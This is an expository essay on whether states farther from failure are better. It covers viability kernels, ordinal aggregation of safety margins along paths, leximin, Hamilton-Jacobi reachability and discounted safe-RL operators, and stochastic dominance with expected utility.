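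The model shows that a cell's chemistry can determine which conditions lead to death, and how much change would prevent it, without anyone choosing a limit, but it doesn't show that death is bad for the cell. A candle flame also keeps itself going, since its heat melts the wax that feeds it. One could calculate how much extra oxygen a dying flame needs, but few people would say that going out is bad for the flame. Barandiaran and Egbert treat norms as only one of three conditions for being an agent, and they accept that their cell may not meet the other two. They also concede that the cell seeks food independently of its metabolism, and so follows its norms blindly. So the premise that failure is bad for the system needs a further account of which self-maintaining things have a good of their own.

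A rival account derives an organism's norms from evolution. On this view, which Barandiaran and Egbert associate with the philosopher Ruth Millikan, a trait works properly if it does what natural selection favoured it for. Pacific salmon die after spawning, but if reproduction sets the standard, their death is a failure only when it comes before they spawn.

### Who draws the boundary

In *Deriving The Intrinsic Viability Constraint of an Emergent Individual from First Principles*, Beer, McShaffrey and Gaul distinguish limits that a modeller imposes from limits that arise from the system's own organization. Imposed limits are by far the more common. For example, a modeller may declare a cell dead once some chemical falls below a chosen concentration.

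To show that intrinsic limits are possible, Beer and colleagues worked one out completely for a glider, a small moving pattern in the Game of Life. The game is a grid of cells that switch on and off by fixed rules. They took a block of 78 cells, enough to hold a glider and the surroundings that affect its next steps, and sorted all $2^{78}$ ways of filling it. About 144,000 trillion of these contain a glider that the next step destroys. Only about 183 trillion contain one that survives the step, or roughly one glider in 786. The rules of the grid determine which surroundings break the pattern, so nobody had to choose a threshold.

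Even here, Beer and colleagues acknowledge that the result depends partly on the observer. They count a glider as destroyed if anything disrupts its organization. If they instead considered it the same glider when it breaks up and immediately re-forms, the boundary would move. And the derivation only sorts configurations into classes, without giving a distance between them.

Physics offers another way to avoid choosing a limit. Kolchinsky and Wolpert (2018), in *Semantic information, autonomous agency, and nonequilibrium statistical physics*, wanted to measure how much of a system's information about its environment helps it continue to exist. For this they needed a "viability function", a number for how far the system still exists at a given time. They chose negative entropy,

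$$V = \sum_x p(x) \log p(x),$$

where $p(x)$ is the probability that the system is in state $x$. $V$ is highest when the state is certain and falls as the probability spreads out. They chose it because only a tiny share of the ways to arrange an organism's atoms are alive. For *E. coli*, they cite an estimate of about one in $2^{46{,}000{,}000}$. If the probability spreads over many arrangements, very little of it can fall on the living ones.

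Kolchinsky and Wolpert note that low entropy is necessary but not sufficient for staying alive. Suppose one bacterium is equally likely to be in any of four living states, and another is certain to be in one dead state. With logarithms to base 2, the living bacterium has $V = -2$ and the dead one has $V = 0$, so the function ranks the dead one higher. Ranking by the probability of being in a living state would avoid this, but someone would have to specify which states are living.

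Kolchinsky and Wolpert admit that the scientist analysing the system chooses the viability function, just as an outsider chooses a utility function, but they see three differences. A viability function must apply to any physical system, including a rock or a galaxy, whereas utility functions are usually specific to a situation. Continued existence is almost always necessary for high utility, so a viability function captures something that nearly all utility functions share. Finally, it may be possible in principle to derive a viability function objectively from how the system behaves. The glider example partly does this, although it also shows that some choice can remain.

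Imposed limits often reflect what somebody wants. In *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model*, failure means infections exceed a cap. An epidemic just above the cap differs little from one just below it. A health authority with more hospital beds could set the cap higher, which would increase every state's distance from failure without changing the epidemic.

Someone else usually sets the standard by which an artificial agent's behaviour is judged. Rafiee and Sutton (2026) note in *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* that a reinforcement learning agent can evaluate its own behaviour from experience, including delayed effects, but that the criteria come from outside, through the reward function. They leave open what self-maintenance would mean for such an agent, and suggest battery state, hardware integrity or learned competence. Each would give a different failure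 set. A fully charged walking robot that has lost the ability to walk is far from failure by battery state but has already failed by competence.

### With perfect control, all viable states are equally safe

Even if everyone agrees on the failure set and accepts that failure is bad, a state farther from failure is not necessarily better in a world without chance or error, because survival alone gives every state in the viability kernel the same rank. In the foraging example without chance, the animal always finds its daily meal and survives forever from reserves 2, 3 and 4, so these three states are equally good if only failure matters.

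McShaffrey and Beer's decomposition of viability space also doesn't rank the states from which an organism survives, although it separates deaths by cause. They call a state "asymptotically viable" if an organism starting there never dies, and "transiently viable" if it eventually does. One of their models is a cell with two molecules that help to produce each other. The cell dies if either concentration falls below 0.1, or bursts if their sum exceeds 20. They simulated a million starting states and found a single region of survival, where the cell settles at concentrations of about 13.8 and 4.7.

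In this model, geometric distance from failure doesn't separate cells that survive from cells that die. A cell in the resting state survives, though it is only 1.06 from its nearest limit, the one for bursting. A cell with concentrations of 3 and 2 is farther from its nearest limit, at 1.9, but both molecules run down and it dies.

The natural reply is that no real system has perfect control, since wind, sensor errors or a lack of food can disturb it. McShaffrey and Beer allow for this by calling a surviving state robust only if all states within some small distance of it lead to the same lasting condition. Their cell has a second balance point, at about 4.0 and 2.4, where it would stay forever if nothing disturbed it. But an arbitrarily small push in the wrong direction from there kills it, whereas the resting state at 13.8 and 4.7 withstands small pushes. If disturbances are possible, then,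 robust surviving states rank above the others.

Comparing disturbances by size gives more ranks. In Barandiaran and Egbert's model, the field is zero throughout the viable region, so all viable states tie. But we can also rank them by how far the food supply could permanently fall before the cell would start to die. The last column below combines this with the jump in food that a precarious cell needs. It shows the food supply minus the smallest supply that would keep the cell alive.

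| Metabolism $A$ | Food $F$ | Outcome if food stays fixed | Food to spare |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.0 | dies | −0.3 |
| 5 | 1.0 | dies | −0.1 |
| 2 | 1.4 | survives | +0.1 |
| 7.57 | 1.4 | survives | +0.3 |

The two survivors now have different ranks. The order also differs from a ranking by $A$, the simplest measure of distance from death. Ranking by $A$ would put the dying cell with $A = 5$ above the surviving cell with $A = 2$.

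Probabilities can break the tie as well. Suppose the foraging animal sometimes finds no meal, independently from day to day. Its chances of reaching permanent safety at reserve 4 are then:

| Reserve | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No meals fail | 0% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| One meal in 10 fails | 0% | 89% | 99% | 100% |
| One meal in 1,000 fails | 0% | 99.9% | 99.9999% | 100% |

*Stochastic viability and dynamic programming* (2010) uses such probabilities to define a kernel for each confidence level β, the set of states from which the best policy avoids failure with probability at least β. If one meal in ten fails, the kernel is {2, 3, 4} at 85%, {3, 4} at 95%, and {4} at 100%. A state ranks higher if it remains in the kernel at a higher confidence level.

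Uncertainty doesn't always produce finer ranks. For any one set of scenarios, a state of the epidemic is either inside the robust viability kernel or outside it, which again gives two ranks. The kernel also depends on which scenarios are included. *Robust Viability Analysis of a Controlled Epidemiological Model* makes what it calls a strong assumption, that the conditions possible in each period don't depend on what happened before, so the worst conditions can recur every time. If bad periods tended to be followed by better ones, fewer scenarios would be possible, and more states might count as safe.

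The reply succeeds for real systems, but it changes the basis of the ranking. A state ranks higher because it withstands more disturbance or survives more often, and distance matters only where it corresponds to one of these. The same states can rank differently under different disturbances, so the claim that "farther from failure is safer" needs to specify the disturbance.

The order also doesn't show how much safer one state is than another. In the table of meals, reserve 3 ranks above reserve 2 however rare failed meals are, but its advantage is about 10 percentage points when one meal in ten fails and 0.1 when one in a thousand does. An animal needs to know the size of that advantage to decide whether to run a risk for one more unit of fat.

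### When survival is a means to something else

The hardest premise to defend is that states other than failure matter only through their bearing on failure. Barandiaran and Egbert accept something close to it for their cell, since they say the system doesn't have to do anything in the viable region. They also suggest that more complex organisms may have several separate viable regions, each with its own way of living. The field is zero in all of them, so it gives no reason to prefer one way of living to another. This may be acceptable for a bacterium, but it is much less plausible for an animal that could live its life in either pain or comfort with the same chance of survival.

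Kolchinsky and Wolpert observe that high utility almost always requires survival. If an agent must survive to get anything it wants, failure is bad for it, whatever its aims are. But it doesn't follow that being farther from failure always makes the agent better off, just as a marathon runner needs food but doesn't always run faster by eating more.

Some aims require operating close to failure. Suppose an ambulance has the same brakes as the earlier cars, and its driver can always see 50 m of clear road. At 5 m/s the stopping margin is 47.5 m, and a 10 km trip takes 33 minutes. At 20 m/s the margin is 10 m, and the trip takes a little over 8 minutes. Ranking by stopping margin puts 5 m/s first, whether or not the brakes and the driver are perfectly reliable. If they are, the slower speed adds no safety and delays the patient by 25 minutes. If they aren't, the slower speed is safer, and somebody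 has to weigh the added safety against the delay.

A defender of the argument could redefine failure to include arriving too late. The ambulance would then have a stopping limit and a time limit, and driving slowly would bring it closer to the time limit. This preserves the premise, but every aim must now be included in the definition of failure as a threshold. If the threshold is 15 minutes, arrivals after 8 and 14 minutes both count as success, although the patient may be much better off with the earlier one. Ranking them by their distance from the threshold would put them in the right order, but only because an earlier arrival is better for the patient.

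### Better for the system, and better

What is good for a system need not be good overall. McShaffrey and Beer mention that biologists want to know when a cell properly commits to death. Many cells in a healthy body die in a controlled way, which affects the body very differently from uncontrolled cell death. Yet both kinds of death are failures when measured by the cell's own survival.

A tumour cell illustrates the three meanings of "better". Before treatment it divides freely and withstands most disturbances, and after a course of drugs it is close to death. The earlier state is better for survival, which researchers can establish by experiment. Whether it is better for the cell depends on whether a cell has a good of its own, which neither the experiment nor Barandiaran and Egbert's model settles. The earlier state is worse for the patient, so a doctor who ranked the cell's states by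 distance from failure would have to reverse the order before using it to choose a treatment.

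## From a ranking of states to a ranking of paths

Suppose everyone accepts a ranking of states and each plan leads to one known path. The ranking settles the choice between plans if only the final state matters, but often doesn't if the states along the way matter too.

For example, suppose a ship can reach its anchorage by two routes, and its safety margin is the depth of water under its keel. At three successive points, the margins are 3, 3 and 1 metres on route A and 2, 2 and 2 metres on route B. Route A is safer at the first two points and route B is safer at the last, so a point-by-point comparison doesn't rank them.

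Ranking routes by the sum of their margins, like ranking them by the average, depends on the sizes of the steps between margins. The sums are 7 for A and 6 for B. Compared with B, route A has a 3 in place of a 2 twice and a 1 in place of a 2 once, so its sum is higher only if the step between 1 and 2 is less than twice the step between 2 and 3. Replacing 1, 2 and 3 with 1, 4 and 5 preserves their order but makes the lower step three times as large as the upper one, and B then has the higher sum, 12 to 11.

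| Rule | A | B | A, rescaled | B, rescaled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sum | 7 | 6 | 11 | 12 |
| Minimum | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Last state | 1 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| Median | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |
| Maximum | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 |

Only the ranking by sum changes with the scale. Each of the other rules gives the same ranking on both scales. Ranking by the worst or last state puts B first, while ranking by the median or best state puts A first.

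### Rules that survive every rescaling

Marichal and Mesiar (2009), in *Meaningful aggregation functions mapping ordinal scales into an ordinal scale*, survey the rules that have this property. A rule $F$ turns the margins $x_1, \dots, x_n$ into a single score. It is order-invariant if rescaling the margins rescales the score in the same way:

$$F(\varphi(x_1), \dots, \varphi(x_n)) = \varphi(F(x_1, \dots, x_n))$$

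for every strictly increasing $\varphi$ that maps the range of possible margins onto itself. Suppose that this range is an interval without a lowest or highest value, and that $F$ is nondecreasing, meaning that raising a margin never lowers the score. Then $F$ can only combine minimums, maximums and single margins, such as the last one. The same conclusion follows if $F$ is continuous instead of nondecreasing. If, in addition, the sequence in which the states occur makes no difference, $F$ must be an order statistic: the lowest margin, the second lowest, and so on up to the highest. With an odd number of states, the median is one of these.

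Order invariance rules out averages. Suppose a rule gave route A, whose margins are all 1 or 3, a score of 2.5. Some rescaling keeps 1 and 3 fixed but moves 2.5 to 2.6. The score must stay at 2.5 because the margins haven't changed, but order invariance requires it to become 2.6. The score must therefore be one of the path's own margins. The choice of margin can depend only on how the margins are ordered, because any path can be rescaled into any other with the same ordering. For example, a rule that picks the last margin of 3, 3, 1 must also pick the last margin of 5, 5, 1. If the rule is nondecreasing or continuous, its choices for different orderings must also be consistent with each other, which excludes most of the remaining possibilities.

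For a path of two states, only four rules remain: the first margin, the second margin, the lower of the two and the higher of the two. For three states there are 18, including combinations such as the lower of the last margin and the higher of the first two.

If a rule doesn't have to be nondecreasing or continuous, some odd rules qualify. One scores a path by its most frequent margin and breaks ties by choosing the lowest. Route A scores 3 under this rule. If its first margin rises from 3 to 4, all three margins are different and the score falls to 1, so a safer path gets a worse score.

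Little changes if we require only that comparisons between paths survive rescaling and let the score itself be on any scale. Marichal and Mesiar show that a nondecreasing rule of this kind is either constant or a strictly increasing function of one of the rules above.

More rules are possible if the range of margins has an endpoint that no rescaling can move, and failure can be that endpoint. Suppose failure has margin 0 and nothing is worse. A rule can then score any path that touches 0 as 0, and every other path by its last margin. This rule is nondecreasing and order-invariant but not continuous, because a tiny drop in one margin can send the score from high to zero. A ranking of states is therefore enough to rank paths that avoid failure above those that don't, and to rank the surviving paths by where they end.

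### Margins without a common scale

All this assumes that the same rescaling applies to every margin, so that margins at different points can be compared. That is reasonable if every margin is the depth of water under a keel, but less so if the first leg of a voyage has a margin in metres of water, the second in tonnes of fuel and the third in hours before the port closes.

If each margin has its own ordinal scale, the only rules left rank states by a single margin, regardless of the others. In the example from the discussion of units, animal X is 2 units of fat and 6 degrees from its limits, and animal Y is 4 units and 3 degrees away. Suppose a rule ranks Y above X. Rescaling fat and temperature separately can turn these four numbers into those of any other pair in which one animal has more fat to spare and the other has more degrees. The rule must therefore rank the animal with more fat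 to spare higher in every such pair, however small its advantage in fat and however large its disadvantage in temperature. If the rule ranks X above Y, it must instead rank the animal with more degrees to spare higher in every such pair.

Ranking X and Y as equal doesn't solve the problem, because every such conflict would then be a tie. Y would also tie with an animal at 1 unit and 5 degrees, so X would tie with that animal too, although X is better off in both respects.

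Marichal and Mesiar give the general result for margins that have no lowest or highest possible value. If a rule preserves comparisons however the margins are separately rescaled, it depends on at most one of them. If it must also treat all the margins alike, it is constant and ranks nothing. Even the minimum doesn't preserve comparisons under separate rescaling, as the change in the unit of fat showed.

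### Comparing the worst states, then the next worst

With a common scale, paths can be ranked by their minimum margin, but this ignores every state except the worst. Paths with margins 1, 1, 1 and 1, 3, 3 tie, though the second is at least as safe at every step. Leximin, short for "lexical maximin", breaks such ties. It sorts each path's margins from lowest to highest and compares the lowest, then the next lowest if those are equal, and so on. It therefore ranks 1, 3, 3 above 1, 1, 1, and route B above route A.

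Leximin uses only comparisons, so a common rescaling doesn't change its ranking, yet it isn't among the rules above. Marichal (2009), in *Aggregation functions for decision making*, explains that leximin is a ranking procedure, whereas an aggregation function assigns a number to each set of values. If margins can take any value in an interval, no real-valued function represents leximin. Leximin has the same structure as ranking the points of a plane by one coordinate and using the other to break ties.

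Leximin comes from welfare economics, where the numbers describe different people instead of different moments. d'Aspremont and Gevers (1977), in *Equity and the Informational Basis of Collective Choice*, studied a planner who ranks social options based on everyone's utilities. They required that the ranking of two options depend only on people's utilities in those options, and that an option that is better for someone and worse for nobody rank higher. Which rankings remain possible depends on which comparisons between people's utilities are meaningful.

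- If each person's utility has its own ordinal scale, one person must be a dictator, whose strict preferences always decide. This is a version of Kenneth Arrow's impossibility theorem, and it parallels the result about separate margins.
- If everyone shares one ordinal scale, levels of utility can be compared. Suppose the planner also ignores people's names and disregards anyone who is indifferent between all the options. Then only leximin and its mirror image, leximax, remain. Leximax starts from the best-off person. A further condition that rules out leximax leaves leximin.
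- If gains can be compared between people but levels can't, ignoring names is enough to single out the sum of utilities.

For paths, the counterpart of an indifferent person is a moment at which both paths have the same margin. A shared past consists entirely of such moments, and it seems reasonable that it shouldn't affect which way to go next. Ranking paths by their median margin violates this condition. Suppose a ship has passed two points and can continue through margins of 2, 2, 2 or 1, 1, 3. If both earlier margins were 3, the whole paths have medians of 2 and 3, so the second continuation is better. If both earlier margins were 1, the medians are 2 and 1, so the first is better. A captain who maximizes the median therefore has to know the ship's earlier margins as well as its present state. Under leximin the shared margins cancel out, so they don't affect the choice.

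Leximin can't weigh a small loss against a large gain. Suppose two paths agree except at two moments, where one has margins of 2 and 3 and the other has 1 and 9. Leximin picks the first, and would still pick it if the 9 became 1,000, because a rescaling that preserves the order of the margins can make that change. *Social Welfare Functionals and Interpersonal Comparability* (d'Aspremont and Gevers, 2001) reports the corresponding criticism for people, that the slightest gain to the worst-off person takes priority over possibly very large losses to everyone else. Someone who finds this unacceptable for paths needs a scale that measures the size of the differences between margins as well as their order.

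Leximin can also fail to distinguish between paths that never end. Suppose one path has a margin of 1 at every step and another alternates between 1 and 3. Both sorted lists begin with infinitely many 1s, so the comparison never reaches the 3s.

### The choice of moment and quantile

The order of states doesn't determine which of the surviving rules to use. This is a problem for any definition of optimization as a process that reliably moves the world up a ranking of states, if the ranking has no numbers for how good each state is. To compare two optimizers, we have to choose when to compare them. In the ship example, A is ahead at the first two points and B at the third. If the process never stops, we have to decide when it has settled enough to be judged.

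Looking at the whole path avoids this choice but requires choosing a quantile. A low quantile, such as the minimum, favours optimizers that prevent their results from getting worse, while a high one, such as the maximum, favours those that reach a good state once, even if they lose it immediately. Numbering the states from worst to best and averaging the numbers would remove the need for a quantile, but it would treat all steps between adjacent states as equal.

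Another rule requires each state on a path to be at least as good as the one before. This excludes detours, so a path with margins of 2, 1, 4 fails, although it ends higher than 2, 2, 2, which passes. One can also split the path into episodes and require improvement from one episode to the next, but then one must decide how long an episode is and how to rank the states within it.

A defender of the ordinal definition can reply that no aggregation is necessary. If a state is a complete description of the world, it includes memories, records and other traces of the past, so anyone who cares about the past can rank final states by those traces. This reply works for a captain who wants a logbook without near misses, but it still requires a final moment, and it fails for someone who thinks a pain mattered even if it left no trace.

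If the ranking measures distance from failure, the choice is less arbitrary. A path fails if its margin ever enters the failure range, so the minimum always separates paths that fail from paths that don't. The median and maximum can miss a failure. For example, a ship that runs aground at the last of three points may have had plenty of water at the other two. The last state is enough to identify failed paths if the system can't leave the failure set. For a surviving path, the last state also reflects any recovery from a close call, whereas the minimum never does. Whether the minimum or the last state is better depends on why the margin matters.

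### The worst margin as a value function

Control engineers often use the minimum. They call the approach Hamilton-Jacobi reachability, after the type of differential equation that gives the answer in continuous time. The traditional method divides the state space into a grid, and the computation it needs grows exponentially with the number of state variables. For this reason, according to *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability in Reinforcement Learning* (Ganai, Gao and Herbert, 2024), engineers had used it on systems with at most six variables. Researchers have therefore turned to reinforcement learning to estimate the same quantity.

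Let the margin $g(s)$ be negative in failed states and zero or positive in all others. The worst-margin value of a state is the highest minimum that any policy can achieve from there:

$$V(s) = \max_{\pi} \min_{t \geq 0} g(s_t), \qquad s_0 = s.$$

The minimum over the whole path is the smaller of two numbers, the present margin and the minimum over the rest of the path. The present margin is the same for every policy, so the best policy is the one that makes the minimum over the rest as high as possible. Once the first action has led to a state $s'$, the best achievable minimum from there is $V(s')$. Therefore

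$$V(s) = \min\left\{ g(s),\; \max_{a} V(s') \right\}.$$

*CrossSafe* (2026) applies the method to safety filters for robots. It uses this equation and the resulting policy, which always takes the action with the highest $V(s')$.

For the cars from earlier, if $g$ is the distance to the wall, the worst-margin value is $d - v^2/10$, which is the stopping margin. The equation thus turns the distance to the wall at one moment into the smallest distance over the whole path.

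For any threshold $c$, $V(s) \geq c$ holds exactly when some policy keeps the margin at $c$ or above forever. The states that satisfy this condition for $c = 0$ form the viability kernel, and higher thresholds rank the states inside it.

The value also respects the order of the margins. Replace $g$ with $\varphi(g)$, where $\varphi$ is strictly increasing, and suppose for simplicity that there are finitely many states. The state with the smallest $g$ on a path also has the smallest $\varphi(g)$, so the path's minimum changes from $m$ to $\varphi(m)$. The path with the largest minimum is still the same one, so

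$$V_{\varphi}(s) = \max_{\pi} \min_{t} \varphi(g(s_t)) = \varphi\left( \max_{\pi} \min_{t} g(s_t) \right) = \varphi(V(s)).$$

Every state keeps its rank, and the best policies stay the best. If $\varphi(0) = 0$ as well, the boundary between safe and failed states stays at zero. The argument still holds if an opponent chooses the worst possible disturbance, because this only adds another minimum. Lotteries over paths do affect the argument, because they are usually evaluated by taking averages.

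Replacing the minimum over time with a maximum gives a maximum-reward objective, under which a path counts for as much as its best state:

$$V(s) = \max\left\{ g(s),\; \max_{a} V(s') \right\}.$$

This suits a chemist who needs one good compound and doesn't care how many poor ones came before it. It is just as ordinal, but it gives the agent no reason to hurry. If the best state is one step away and the agent can also wait, moving and waiting have the same value, so an agent that chooses by value alone may wait forever. Discounting would break the tie, but it would also make the sizes of the numbers matter again.

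### What discounting changes

Discounting is also common in the worst-margin case, but for a different reason: without it, a learning algorithm can settle on the wrong value. Suppose the ship stays at anchor with 2 m of water under its keel. The equation becomes $V = \min\{2, V\}$, which is true of every number up to 2. The correct value is 2, but a learning algorithm that starts with an estimate of −5 will never change it. This happens because the equation does not define a contraction, which is an update that brings any two estimates closer together by at least a fixed factor. Repeating a contraction leads to a single answer from any starting point.

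Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *λ-Reachability*, credit Jaime Fisac and colleagues with the usual solution, published in 2019. With the sign convention used here, it is

$$V(s) = (1 - \gamma)\, g(s) + \gamma \min\left\{ g(s),\; \max_{a} V(s') \right\}.$$

At anchor, only $V = 2$ now satisfies the equation. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, the solution approaches the true worst margin.

For any smaller $\gamma$, however, the value is a weighted average, and its ranking depends on the scale. Suppose that each route ends at an anchorage where the margin stays at its last value, and let $\gamma = 0.6$. Route B scores 2. For route A, the calculation runs backwards from the anchorage:

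- At the last point the value is 1.
- At the middle point it is $0.4 \times 3 + 0.6 \times 1 = 1.8$.
- At the first point it is $0.4 \times 3 + 0.6 \times 1.8 = 2.28$.

A therefore ranks first, although its worst margin is lower. After the rescaling to 1, 4 and 5, A scores 3.56 and B scores 4, so B ranks first.

In general, A scores $3 - 2\gamma^2$ on the original scale and $5 - 4\gamma^2$ on the new one. The two scales disagree when $\gamma$ is between about 0.71 and 0.87. Above that range, both rank B first, as the minimum does. But no fixed $\gamma$ below 1 ranks B first on every scale. Even at $\gamma = 0.99$, replacing the margin 3 with 60 and leaving 1 and 2 unchanged puts A ahead again, by 2.17 to 2.

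Chen and colleagues note that $\gamma$ can be read as the probability that the episode continues. A voyage on route A then has a 40% chance of ending at the first point and a 24% chance of ending at the second, with a worst margin of 3 in both cases. In the remaining 36% of cases, the worst margin is 1. The sizes of the steps matter again because the route's value is now the average of these margins, 2.28.

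Discounting can also misclassify a state as safe by giving it a positive value when failure is unavoidable. Suppose a ship has a margin of 3 now and will run aground at the next step whatever it does, with a margin of −1 from then on. At $\gamma = 0.6$ its value is $0.4 \times 3 - 0.6 \times 1 = 0.6$.

### What the operators of 2026 repair

Several methods published in 2026 tackle these problems, and they preserve different parts of the original ranking.

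El-Hajj, Solanki and colleagues (2026), in *Reachability-Preserving Bellman Operator for the Discounted Reach-Cost Value Function*, multiply each margin by the discount instead of averaging it with later ones. They work out the theory for reaching a target and note that avoiding failure is analogous. In discrete steps, the value for avoiding failure is the highest achievable minimum of $\gamma^t g(s_t)$. Because $\gamma^t$ is positive, it never changes a margin's sign, so the value is negative exactly for the failed and doomed states. The update is also a contraction. The doomed ship is now classified correctly, with a value of −0.6 at $\gamma = 0.6$.

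The order within each class is not preserved. Over an infinite period, $\gamma^t g(s_t)$ shrinks towards zero on any path that stays safe, so all viable states tie at zero. Doomed states still have different values, but these depend on both the depth of the failure and its delay. At $\gamma = 0.6$, running aground by 1 m after one step scores −0.6, and running aground by 2 m after three steps scores −0.43, so the deeper failure ranks higher because it comes later. If a rescaling replaces −2 with −5, the deeper failure scores −1.08 and ranks lower.

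Small values also cause a practical problem. With $\gamma = 0.99$, a failure of depth 1 that lies 500 steps ahead has a value of only −0.007, which a slight error in a neural network's estimate can hide. Wang and Zhang (2026), in *Monotone Viability Learning for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning*, avoid this by learning yes-or-no answers in place of margins. They start with the set $K_0$ of all states that have not failed. Each later set keeps only the states from which some action leads back into the current set:

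$$K_{k+1} = \{\, s \in K_k : \text{some action leads from } s \text{ into } K_k \,\}.$$

A state in $K_k$ can stay safe for at least $k$ more steps. For the animal without chance, $K_0$ is $\{1, 2, 3, 4\}$, and $K_1$ and all later sets are $\{2, 3, 4\}$. Wang and Zhang prove that the sets shrink to the viability kernel under mild conditions, without discounting. Only the sign of the margin matters here, so rescaling the margin has no effect if zero stays in place. Ordering the doomed states by the round in which they drop out also ranks them by time to failure. Repeating the procedure with thresholds above zero could rank the viable states as well.

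The algorithm learns the sets from recorded data. Wrongly removing a state is worse than wrongly keeping one, because a later round can still remove a state that was kept, while a removed state never returns and others that depended on it may drop out too. The algorithm therefore protects states from which the data contain a long enough safe run. The resulting controller kept average safety costs within the limit on all 17 simulated robot and driving tasks and had the lowest average cost of the methods compared. The guarantee that the algorithm recovers the right set from data covers only deterministic systems.

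Chen and colleagues keep the margins but control stability and accuracy with separate parameters, $\delta$ and $\lambda$. In the 2019 equation, raising $\gamma$ makes the answer more accurate but learning less stable. Their update looks ahead a random number of steps $n$, which averages $1/(1 - \lambda)$, and takes the worst margin seen so far. With probability $\delta^n$, it also includes the current estimate for the state it has reached. Any $\delta$ below 1 makes the update a contraction, and accuracy improves as $\lambda$ approaches 1. On simulated and real humanoid robots, the method estimated safety margins and the boundary of the safe set more accurately than methods that look one step ahead.

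Route A's true worst margin is 1. The new value is 1.006 with $\lambda = 0.99$ and $\delta = 0.9$, while the 2019 equation gives 1.04 with $\gamma = 0.99$. The new value is closer, but it still averages over different path lengths, so an extreme enough rescaling still reverses the ranking. For example, replacing 3 with 400 puts A ahead of B.

When a margin has to be weighed against something else, its numerical values matter as well as their order. *A Unified Bellman Operator for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (Rao, Jayanth and colleagues, 2026) combines a task and a safety requirement in one value function. Its operator keeps the 2019 form of discounting for safety and uses the safety value as a cap on the total reward the agent can expect from its task. The agent pursues the task where the expected reward is below the cap and pursues safety elsewhere. In simulated control tasks,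 the trained agents had almost no safety violations.

The cap compares the margin, measured in metres of water for example, with units of reward. If the expected reward is 50 and the safety value is 3 m, the cap applies and the agent attends to safety. If the same margin is measured in centimetres, the safety value is 300 and the agent attends to its task. Rao and colleagues therefore build a scaling function into the margin to match the scale of the task's returns. Somebody has to choose that function, and they can't base the choice on the order of the states.

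## Choosing between risky prospects

When chance affects the result of a plan, the choice is between lotteries rather than known paths. Averaging over the outcomes of a lottery raises the same difficulty as averaging over the states of a path, because an average depends on the sizes of the steps between states. The order of the states alone still settles some of these choices.

Suppose the animal with reserves from 0 to 4 can forage in one of two patches, and only its reserve at the end of the day matters. Patch P leaves it at reserve 1, 2 or 3 with probabilities of 20%, 30% and 50%. Patch Q's probabilities are 30%, 30% and 40%. P gives an 80% chance of ending at 2 or higher, against 70% for Q, and a 50% chance of ending at 3, against 40%. P is at least as likely as Q to leave the animal at or above any level it needs.

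### When every increasing utility agrees

Economists call this relation first-order stochastic dominance. A lottery $X$ dominates a lottery $Y$ if, for every state $s$,

$$P(X \succeq s) \geq P(Y \succeq s),$$

where $P(X \succeq s)$ is the probability that $X$ yields a state at least as good as $s$. The definition uses only probabilities and the order of the states, so an order-preserving rescaling makes no difference to it.

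Wu, Zhao and Wu (2026), in *Distributional Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, credit Hadar and Russell (1969) with the theorem that links dominance to utility. $X$ dominates $Y$ exactly when the expected utility of $X$ is at least as high as that of $Y$ under every nondecreasing utility function. To see why, number the states from 1 (worst) to $n$ (best). The expected utility of $X$ is then the utility of the worst state plus each step up, weighted by the chance of getting that far:

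$$\mathbb{E}[u(X)] = u(1) + \sum_{k=2}^{n} \left[u(k) - u(k-1)\right] P(X \geq k).$$

No step is negative. If $X$ has at least as high a chance as $Y$ of reaching every level, its sum is therefore at least as high, whatever the sizes of the steps. Conversely, suppose $Y$ has the better chance of reaching some level $k$. Then a utility function that is 0 below $k$ and 1 from $k$ upwards favours $Y$. (Adding a tiny slope makes this function strictly increasing without changing its verdict.)

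Such a function treats every state below $k$ as failure and every other state as success. So $X$ dominates $Y$ exactly when, for every $k$, $X$ is at least as likely as $Y$ to avoid failure.

Wu and colleagues use dominance to infer rewards from an expert's behaviour. The usual methods look for rewards under which the expert's average return is at least as high as the learner's, while theirs compares the whole distributions of returns. It minimizes any violation of dominance, measured as an area between two curves. Whether a violation exists depends only on the order of the returns, but its area also depends on their scale.

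Many pairs of lotteries remain unranked. Take four states. Lottery A gives a 50% chance of the best and a 50% chance of the third-best. Lottery B gives a 99% chance of the second-best and a 1% chance of the fourth-best. B has the better chance of reaching at least the second-best state (99% against 50%), but A has the better chance of the best state (50% against 0%) and of avoiding the worst (100% against 99%). Increasing utility functions therefore disagree:

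| Utility of the fourth-best, third-best, second-best and best state | Expected utility of A | Expected utility of B |
|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3, 10 | 6 | 2.98 |
| 1, 2, 9, 10 | 6 | 8.92 |
| 1, 2, 3, 4 | 3 | 2.98 |

The first two rows order the states in the same way but lead to different choices. In the last row, which numbers the states in order, A wins by 0.02, but the equal steps between states are as much an assumption as any other spacing. A rule that compares only the worst possible outcomes could still pick A from the order alone. Weighing each outcome by its probability requires knowing how large the steps are.

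### How choices between lotteries fix a scale

Von Neumann and Morgenstern showed how to obtain the sizes of the steps from a person's preferences over lotteries. Write $pL + (1-p)N$ for the compound lottery that gives lottery $L$ with probability $p$ and lottery $N$ otherwise. They assume that the person's ranking of lotteries is complete and transitive, in the same sense as a ranking of states, and that it meets two further conditions:

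- **Continuity:** if $M$ ranks between $L$ and $N$, some probability $p$ makes the person indifferent between $M$ and $pL + (1-p)N$.
- **Independence:** $L \succeq M$ exactly when $pL + (1-p)N \succeq pM + (1-p)N$, for any lottery $N$ and any $p$ above 0.

If the preferences meet all four, there is a utility function $u$ on the outcomes such that $L \succeq M$ exactly when the expected value of $u$ is at least as high under $L$ as under $M$. Any other function with this property has the form $au + b$ with $a > 0$.

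The proof also gives a way to measure utility. The worst of the four states is assigned 0 and the best is assigned 1. The utility of each state in between is the probability $p$ at which the person is indifferent between having that state for sure and a lottery that gives the best state with probability $p$ and the worst state otherwise. If the person is indifferent at 90% for the second-best state and at 20% for the third-best, those states have utilities of 0.9 and 0.2.

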